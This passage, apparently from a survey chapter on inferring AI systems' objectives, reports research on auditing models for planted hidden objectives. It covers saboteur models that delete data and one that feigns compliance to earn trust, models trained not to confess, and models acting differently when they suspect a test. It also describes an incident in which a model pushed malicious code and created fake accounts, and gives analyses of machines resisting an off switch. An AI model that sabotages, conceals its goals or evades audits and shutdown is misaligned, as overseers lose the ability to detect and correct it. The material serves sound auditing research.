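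Starting from the recipe is harder, because a search for texts similar to a chocolate omelette recipe finds other recipes. But some of the features active while the model writes the recipe represent reward models' mistakes. The experimenters switched these features on and off and established that they caused the chocolate to appear. This is better evidence of an objective than either the documents or the odd recipes, because it links the suspected reason to a particular act.

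Only one team lacked access to the model's weights and training data, so some of the difference in results may reflect the teams' skill. The successful teams also found the objective described in the training data, and Anthropic warns that the data behind a real fault may contain no such explanation. Because these teams did not infer the objective from behaviour alone, their success does not conflict with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

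In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025), Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues planted the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B, a model that anyone can download. Two ways of questioning almost never got their model to mention reward models' mistakes, though they had worked on Anthropic's model in 1.2% and 11.4% of attempts. However, a single feature inside the model was active when the model quoted a country's population for no reason, recommended a film or told users to vote, all of which were on the list of mistakes. The same feature was active on the documents that described these mistakes. Sheshadri and colleagues did not test whether auditors could work out the feature's meaning. An auditor might have missed it, because in the original Llama the feature responds mainly to technical text, including chemistry.

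### An AI investigator and 56 models

A human team can play such a game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, instead used an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, which can start afresh as often as needed. It investigated 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or passing impossible programming tests by writing the expected answers into the code.

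The experimenters planted each behaviour in four ways. A model learned the behaviour from either example conversations or documents describing it, then received one of two types of training against confessing. The investigator could always chat with the model, and in most runs it had one additional tool. It submitted ten guesses at the end of each run, which counted as a success if another language model judged any of them correct. The experimenters ran the investigator 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

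| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Model continues plain text outside a chat; a helper AI writes many varied openings | 58.0% |
| Model writes the user's side of a chat; a helper AI writes the prompts | 53.2% |
| A helper AI writes the first words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts and summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
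| Changes to the model's activations meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Much of the best tool's success came on models trained on documents, where it reached 86.6% when the training was of the weaker type. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour tends to reproduce them when it continues plain text, so here too the training material revealed the answer. Tools that read or change a model's activations helped on the same easy group, raising the average from 40.2% to 46.9%, but they made the investigator do worse on models with the stronger training.

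In one case, a model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. Chatting with the model rarely revealed this. When the model had to write the user's side of a conversation, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigating system then compared how the model treated people from different companies and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the experimenters had planted it.

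Often, though, a tool produced the right evidence and the investigator failed to use it, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the *tool-to-agent gap*. In two thirds of the runs that offered the plain-text tool without a helper, the investigator never tried it. With Petri, the investigator relied on Petri's summaries and questioned the model directly only about a third as often as it did without Petri. It recognised excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but recognised a planted concern for animals in only 37, down from 60.

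Sometimes the investigator had the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. For the model that wrote test answers into its code, a sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator responded with general questions about puzzles and code. Petri's summaries of another model explicitly described its growing enthusiasm, which the investigator mistook for sycophancy. As in Ma and colleagues' experiments, thinking of the right hypothesis was harder than checking it. Haiku 4.5 is well behind the best models of late 2026, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow as investigators become more capable.

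The task in most of these runs was easier than the one in Anthropic's game. AuditBench mainly tests whether an investigator can find out *what* a model does. An investigator can report that a model flatters users without saying whether it does so to please them, to keep them talking or to earn high ratings. After Anthropic's teams received an example of odd behaviour, they had to find the reason for it.

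### One transcript among thousands

Every model in AuditBench had something to find, but *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) mixed three saboteurs with two innocent models. All five were versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The saboteurs sometimes deleted data or broke code when they worked on Anthropic's projects, and nobody had trained them to evade an audit. An AI auditor tested the models and produced about 2,100 transcripts. A human researcher then had two hours to examine the results. He classified all five models correctly, rating each saboteur more than 97% likely to be one and each innocent model less than 50% likely.

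The AI auditor's overall reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual transcripts had nearly always flagged the sabotage, but it lost this evidence when it summarised the whole set, because many transcripts from all five models showed lesser misconduct. Averages can hide rare evidence, even when it is strong. If ten transcripts out of 2,000 score 10 instead of 0, the average rises by only 0.05. Yet a single transcript in which a model writes that it has a hidden goal of sabotaging its developer should make an observer much more suspicious, since an innocent model would hardly ever write that. The human succeeded by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

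In one of those transcripts, a saboteur refused an unauthorised order to release another AI model outside the company. In its written reasoning, it had considered that the order might be a test, and that refusing would earn it trust and more freedom for sabotage later. Shah and colleagues had described a hypothetical case like this, in which a system behaves well for the wrong reason. The refusal alone would have looked like good behaviour, but the written reasoning revealed the motive.

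### Stated reasons as evidence

An auditor cannot generally rely on a model's stated reasons. When experimenters changed the activations of AuditBench models to promote honesty, the models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted its time on these false confessions. A stated reason may also appear only after the model has made its decision, as it often did in Okcu and colleagues' experiment.

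Training can also make what a model writes a less reliable guide to what it does. In Sheshadri and colleagues' replication of Anthropic's game, training against confession cut the model's confessions almost to zero, but the model kept exploiting the reward models' mistakes about as often as before. An auditor who read only its explanations would have mistakenly thought its behavior had greatly improved.

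*Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes a technique that trains a model to report its own objectives, on the assumption that the model has some knowledge of them. Anthropic's auditing game partly supports this assumption, since its model named its objective freely until the experimenters trained it not to. Researchers can confirm such reports only when they already know the model's objective. For any other model, they have to hope that the reports are honest too.

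### When a model thinks it is in a test

Other language models, like the saboteur that suspected a test, can often work out or guess whether they are being tested, and they may act differently if they think they are.

In July 2026, UK AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the task in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. No harm resulted.

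Nobody had planted this behaviour, so the investigators had no known answer to check their explanations against. The model's written reasoning often included the claim that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. If the model believed this, it acted on a false belief, like the robot with the old map.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the incident in simulated copies of the original test. Mythos 5 again often argued that its targets were simulated, which was true in the replays, but its reasons did not support that conclusion. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

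A false belief therefore can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps the model's belief about its targets had little influence on its actions, or perhaps it adopted whatever belief would permit the attack. The replays do not show which. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results with other developers' models, and warn that models which give invalid justifications may be harder to monitor. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning.

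Anthropic found two recurring problems in several such incidents. Claude tended to dismiss or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. The second problem looks like the familiar result of leaving something out of an objective. The task description includes the protected data but not bystanders, and the model acts as if bystanders did not matter. But a model trained on human writing has ample opportunity to learn that they do, and Mythos 5's own answers indicate that it had learned this.

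Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays and said more often that they were in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or this awareness caused the improvement.

The attack rate in tests alone cannot distinguish a model that behaves differently when it detects a test from one that does not. Suppose one model attacks in 20% of the situations it classifies as real and never in those it classifies as tests, and that it correctly classifies 90% of tests. It will attack in 2% of tests, and so will a model that attacks in 2% of all situations. Outside the laboratory, the first model will attack ten times as often as the second if it classifies real situations correctly. Repeating the test would give a more precise estimate of the 2% but would not help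 distinguish the two models.

### From planted objectives to unplanned ones

The Mythos 5 investigation was different because nobody had planted the objective. AISI and Anthropic had transcripts and replays, and Anthropic also had the model itself, but the two still disagree about part of the explanation. Planted objectives are probably easier to find in several respects.

Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues showing that narrow training changes a small and readable part of what goes on inside a model. An objective that emerged gradually from months of varied training might leave no such trace, and there might be no document in the training data that describes it. A planted objective can also be stated in a sentence, so experimenters can mark a guess right or wrong. An unplanned one may be vague, or a mixture like the apples and shields in Shah and colleagues' experiments,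 and then none of an investigator's ten guesses would be quite right.

The auditors in these experiments also had good reason to expect a fault. Every model in AuditBench had one, and an auditor succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right. Suppose that in practice one model in a hundred has a hidden objective, and that an audit flags 97% of those models and 5% of the rest. A flagged model would then have only a 16% chance of having a hidden objective. Treutlein and colleagues' human auditor raised no false alarms, but the experiment included only two models without a hidden objective, too few to show whether the true false-alarm rate is nearer 0% or 30%.

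Planted objectives may be harder to find in one respect, because Anthropic and both groups led by Sheshadri trained their models not to confess. An unplanned objective may be easy to see, as Mythos 5's conduct was for anyone who read the transcripts. The objective in Anthropic's game also resembles a real fault. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that exploiting the biases of reward models contributes to the sycophancy users already see in commercial chatbots, and that methods from the game have since informed audits of models awaiting release.

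The results within AuditBench give some idea of how uncertain the transfer is. Averaged over the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours and differed only in how the experimenters had trained those behaviours in. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows where in this range the success rate for an unplanned objective would fall, or whether it would fall outside it, so Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing every tool on many differently trained models. Such tests are more useful for finding weak tools than for certifying a model that has passed an audit.

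## Asking, testing and acting while unsure of the objective

An auditor of an AI system, or a robot trying to work out what its owner wants, may be left with several possible objectives and may have to act anyway. Either can choose actions acceptable under all of them, ask someone who knows, or run a test whose result depends on which objective is the real one.

### A written reward as evidence

Designers write a reward function with certain situations in mind. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues propose that a robot should treat the function as evidence of what its designer wants in those situations. In their example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks of lava, so her function doesn't penalize it, and a robot that follows the function literally may drive straight through it.

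Suppose that Alice's true objective gives weights w to the features of a route, such as the number of dirt or grass squares. The probability that she writes down the weights w̃ is then

P(w̃ | w, M) ∝ exp(β × E[w · φ(ξ)]).

M is the world she has in mind, ξ is a route that a robot following w̃ would take there, and φ(ξ) counts the route's features. The number β measures how good she is at writing reward functions. In other words, designers tend to write functions that lead to good behaviour in the world they have in mind.

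The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer w from w̃. Alice's world contains no lava, so every route in it has a lava count of zero, and the weight on lava drops out of the formula. Her function therefore doesn't change the robot's beliefs about that weight. An exact calculation would require planning a route for every function Alice might have written. One approximation in the paper instead treats the routes that w̃ produces in M as demonstrations by Alice and applies maximum entropy IRL to them.

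The robot must then choose a route. Suppose each dirt square carries a penalty of 1, the direct route crosses four dirt squares and one of lava, and the detour crosses ten dirt squares. The robot assigns equal probability to three values for lava.

| Value of the lava square | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | −24 | −10 |
| 0 | −4 | −10 |
| 20 | 16 | −10 |
| Average | −4 | −10 |
| Worst case | −24 | −10 |

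A robot that maximises the average takes the direct route, just as if it had no doubts about lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot draw a sample of possible weights and choose the route with the best worst case:

maximise over ξ: min over sampled w of w · φ(ξ).

This robot takes the detour. The rule needs a common reference point, because adding a constant to all of one candidate's scores doesn't change which route scores highest under that candidate but can change which candidate is the worst case. Setting the average features of routes in Alice's world to zero worked best in their tests. They also found it safer to take the worst case separately at each step, because a single sampled candidate then doesn't have to give a low score to every kind of terrain at once.

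"Inverse Reward Design" measured how often a robot entered lava on maps that were 5% lava, after a designer had written its reward for maps with only dirt and grass around the target. The robot reliably avoided lava when it had a separate indicator for it. In a harder version, it saw only 50 raw numbers for each square, none of which stood for lava. The method still helped if the designer had fitted the reward directly to those numbers. It did much worse if a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target and the reward depended on those labels. The robot then had to find a weighted sum of the raw numbers that matched behaviour based on the labels, and estimate how uncertain that sum was.

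Under the method, the delivery robot would not treat "ten points for arrival", which the designer wrote with empty roads in mind, as evidence that the designer would accept driving through a playground. This works only if the robot knows which roads the designer had in mind and can represent playgrounds.

### Teaching and helping

In an *assistance game*, the cooperative setting described earlier, the person acts alongside the machine instead of writing a reward function and leaving, as Alice does. They share a reward function that only the person knows, which gives the machine a reason to learn it and the person a reason to teach it.

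Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. A person makes two items, which can be paperclips, staples or one of each. A robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so a person working alone would make two staples. A robot that took this to mean the person generally prefers staples would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, their own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more.

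This kind of teaching is worthwhile when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. Outside that range, 92 items of the preferred kind are worth more than 51 of each. The same paper tested this teaching in a navigation task with 500 randomly chosen reward functions. Robots that learned from instructive demonstrations did better on every measure than robots that watched someone collect as much reward as possible.

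### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose the delivery robot finds nobody at home. It can leave the parcel on the step, take it back to the depot or phone the customer. Leaving the parcel is worth 10 if the customer approves and −40 if not, perhaps because parcels get stolen there. Taking it back is worth 0. If the robot phones, it leaves the parcel only with the customer's approval.

| Probability that the customer approves | Leave it without asking | Ask first, ignoring the cost of the call | Most the answer is worth |
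|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 9.5 | 9.9 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.5 | −15 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.1 | −35 | 1 | 1 |

If the time and annoyance of a call amount to a loss of 2 for the customer, the robot should leave the parcel in the first case, phone in the middle three, and take the parcel back in the last. The customer's answer is most valuable when acting and holding back would otherwise have equal expected value.

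Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, derive the general rule for a robot that can act, switch itself off or let a person decide. If U is the value of the action and the person always decides correctly, letting the person decide is worth

min( P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0] ).

The two terms are the expected benefit of acting when the action is good and the expected harm when it is bad, so the value of a question depends on the stakes as well as the doubt. If a theft cost 400 instead of 40, the answer would be worth 4 even at a probability of 0.99, and the robot should phone. The coding agents described earlier did not follow this rule, since they asked hardly any more questions when a mistake would be irreversible.

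The rule changes if people make mistakes. Suppose the customer gives the wrong answer one time in ten. At a probability of 0.9, asking is worth 7.7 before the cost of the call, compared with 5 for acting. At 0.99, asking is worth 8.87 and acting 9.5, so acting is better even if the call is free. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery, where the car should not let the toddler switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's best choice depends on only five statistics.

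### Language models that ask

Laidlaw and colleagues point out that chatbots are usually trained to produce highly rated single responses, which gives them little reason to reply with a question. Telling them to ask doesn't solve this. In experiments reported in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026), models prompted this way either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information.

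Li and colleagues therefore reward each question by how much the user's reply helps. A separate, frozen model estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the reply, and the reward is the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities. A reply that raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8 gives a reward of ln 4, or about 1.39. A second reward depends on whether the request was ambiguous, so that the model being trained also learns when not to ask. *CLEAT* found that methods with similar rates of asking can differ in how well they judge when to ask.

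A useful question must also be one the user can answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model to favour questions that were both answerable and relevant to a programming task. With the model's questions, the success rate matched GPT-5's at 36.8%, but the model asked an average of 3.0 questions per task, while GPT-5 asked 5.1. *LHAW* (2026) measures the improvement per question directly and also varies how much of a burden the agent believes its questions are.

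The timing of clarification also matters. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed a piece of information from each task and supplied it later in a message, for example that the file should be in a different format. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded on tasks that required software tools.

| When the agent got the missing information | Goal missing | Source of data missing |
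|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| After 10% of the usual number of steps | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

An agent with the wrong goal bases all its work on that goal, so a late correction comes after most of the damage is done, whereas an agent that doesn't know where the data are can often find them by searching. Some task groups were small, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the early drop for goals is large.

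In a further 300 sessions, agents could ask whenever they liked. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, typically at the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. When the missing information was the goal, the two models that did ask usually asked too late. Newer models may have better timing. *AM-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on 48 tasks with missing or ambiguous information, found that the same change to the software around a model could help one model and harm another.

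### Choosing a revealing situation

If an observer cannot ask a system about its objective, or cannot trust the answer, it can look for a situation in which the candidate objectives would lead to different actions. For example, a delivery robot may be heading for blue doors or for the address on the parcel, and a delivery to a customer with a green door would help distinguish the two.

Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, call these situations critical decision points. They score a state s by adding up the disagreement between every pair of candidates:

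M(s) = Σ D(πᵢ(s), πⱼ(s)).

Here πᵢ(s) gives the probabilities of the next action under goal i, and D measures the difference between two sets of probabilities. In the example with customers A, B and C, a junction before A's house distinguishes B from the other two, and A's door distinguishes C from the other two. If D is the difference in the probability of one of the two moves, both places score 1.52.

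The two places are not equally useful once the observer has some evidence. After two left turns, the observer has nearly ruled out B. Another junction of the same kind would then provide 0.02 bits of information on average, while A's door would provide 0.47. (One bit is the information in a fair coin toss.) An observer should therefore consider its current beliefs when choosing a test.

Ghose and colleagues used this idea in a simulated kitchen, where a robot took turns with a simulated cook who was making one of 30 dishes. The robot looked up to four moves ahead. It favoured actions that suited many dishes and led to moves that would change its beliefs about the goal. If the cook might be making a salad or a stew, the robot fetched ingredients common to both and left the cook to put the kale in a bowl or a pan.

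The dishes took 18.7 steps on average, and this robot and its partner needed 0.70 extra steps. A robot designed to gain as much information as possible needed 7.02 extra steps, and one that updated its beliefs without steering the cook needed 11.0. Ghose and colleagues explain that the information-seeking robot committed too early to ingredients that the dish didn't need. In two trials on a physical robot, with one of the researchers as the cook, their method took one and three extra steps, compared with seven to ten for the alternatives.

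They also tested the method in a game of hide-and-seek, where the hider followed one of several secret routes. The seeker showed itself so that the hider would flee towards a critical decision point, and then moved out of sight. The hider resumed its route, which revealed where it was going. When they used physical robots and a researcher steered the hider, the seeker needed 27 steps to catch it. Random exploration took 39 more steps than that, and chasing the hider directly took 24 more.

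An auditor of an AI system has an easier task in one respect, because it can start a copy of the system at the critical decision point without steering it there. The auditor could also train copies of a model towards different candidate objectives and search for prompts to which they respond differently. This would give the auditor something like the robots' list of goals and matching behaviours. But the robots' partners never made mistakes or changed their goals, and their true goals were always on the list, whereas a language model may meet none of these conditions.

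Audits can face the same problem that led the seeker to retreat. While the hider could see the seeker, it made the same evasive move whatever its goal, so its behaviour revealed little about where it was going. Similarly, a model that recognises a test may behave well whatever its objective.

### Confidence in the wrong objective

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) objects that an assistance game replaces the problem of specifying a reward function with the problem of specifying a prior over reward functions. If the prior excludes the true reward function, or the machine is wrong about how the candidate functions score outcomes, more evidence can make it more confident in a wrong objective.

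*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The person knows whether θ is 0 or 1, which are equally likely. One machine in ten has a sign error and calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ. This is always more than 1, so the machine takes the risky action whatever the person says. When θ is 1, the person loses 50. This happens 5% of the time, for an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the 2 that the machine could gain for the person at best.

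An off switch that the machine can ignore doesn't help, because the faulty machine also calculates that carrying on is better than stopping. If the programmers instead hard-code the machine to obey the switch, the person can order the safe action and switch off any machine that disobeys, for an average of 0.9. This remedy fails if the machine can avoid situations where the switch works. Carey concludes that safety should depend on something small that engineers can verify, such as the code that obeys the switch, rather than on the whole prior being right.

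### When there is nothing left to ask

A machine that defers to people because it is unsure of their objective may stop deferring once it has learned all it can. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that it may stop even sooner. Suppose a machine is undecided between two objectives and believes that people know which is right. If it acts now, the best compromise scores 4 under either objective. If it shuts down, people will score 6, so it prefers shutting down to compromising. But it would rather avoid being shut down, if it can, and watch people until it knows the right objective, because it could then score 10.

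One reply is that this is a good outcome if the machine has learned the right objective, since 10 is better than 6 for the people too. The machine needs to defer when it is wrong, so on this view the objection is really about the faulty prior. The objection still shows that people can't rely on the machine's uncertainty to protect them from a faulty prior, because a machine that expects to resolve its doubts also expects to be right afterwards.

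Arbital accepts that a rule for learning what people value may be much simpler to write than a full description of those values, but says that by 2017 nobody had proposed a formal rule that survived criticism. The objection also matters less when a machine still has much to learn, as current systems do.

### Too cautious to be useful

The robot that avoids unfamiliar lava will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. "Inverse Reward Design" acknowledges this problem and suggests that the robot use its doubts to decide what to ask the designer. In the off-switch game, the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Adding further doubt for the sake of safety makes it less useful, and the loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from.

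Laidlaw and colleagues saw caution of this kind emerge in Minecraft. They first trained a building assistant with a standard reinforcement learning method. Early in training, most of its attempts to place or break blocks were mistakes that lost points, so it learned to build little or nothing. Their method trains a network to predict the person's actions and the rewards, and uses these predictions to plan. With this assistant, a simulated person needed 158 building actions instead of 200 and completed more of the house. The assistant contributed about 27% of the goal structure. In one case it built the walls too high, saw the person remove a single extra block, and removed the rest itself. It acted before it was certain, which was reasonable because a misplaced block is easy to remove.

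### Rivals

Competitors, unlike the two sides of an assistance game, can gain by misleading each other. Suppose two firms' robots are racing for loading bays, and one announces that it is going to bay B. A false announcement is as easy to make as a true one, so if the robot would gain by sending its rival to the wrong bay, the rival should give the announcement little weight.

An action is better evidence of a system's objective when the system would lose more by faking it. Suppose a robot bound for bay A would gain 5 points by misleading the rival. It will not make a feint towards B that loses it 8 points, but it may make one that loses it 2. An observer should therefore look for tests in which the observed system would lose more by pretending than it could gain.

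It is difficult to infer an AI system's objective by testing it if the system cares about what happens after the test. Such a system may be willing to behave well throughout an audit if that lets it pursue its objective later. This may be why the saboteur in Anthropic's audit experiment refused an unauthorised order.
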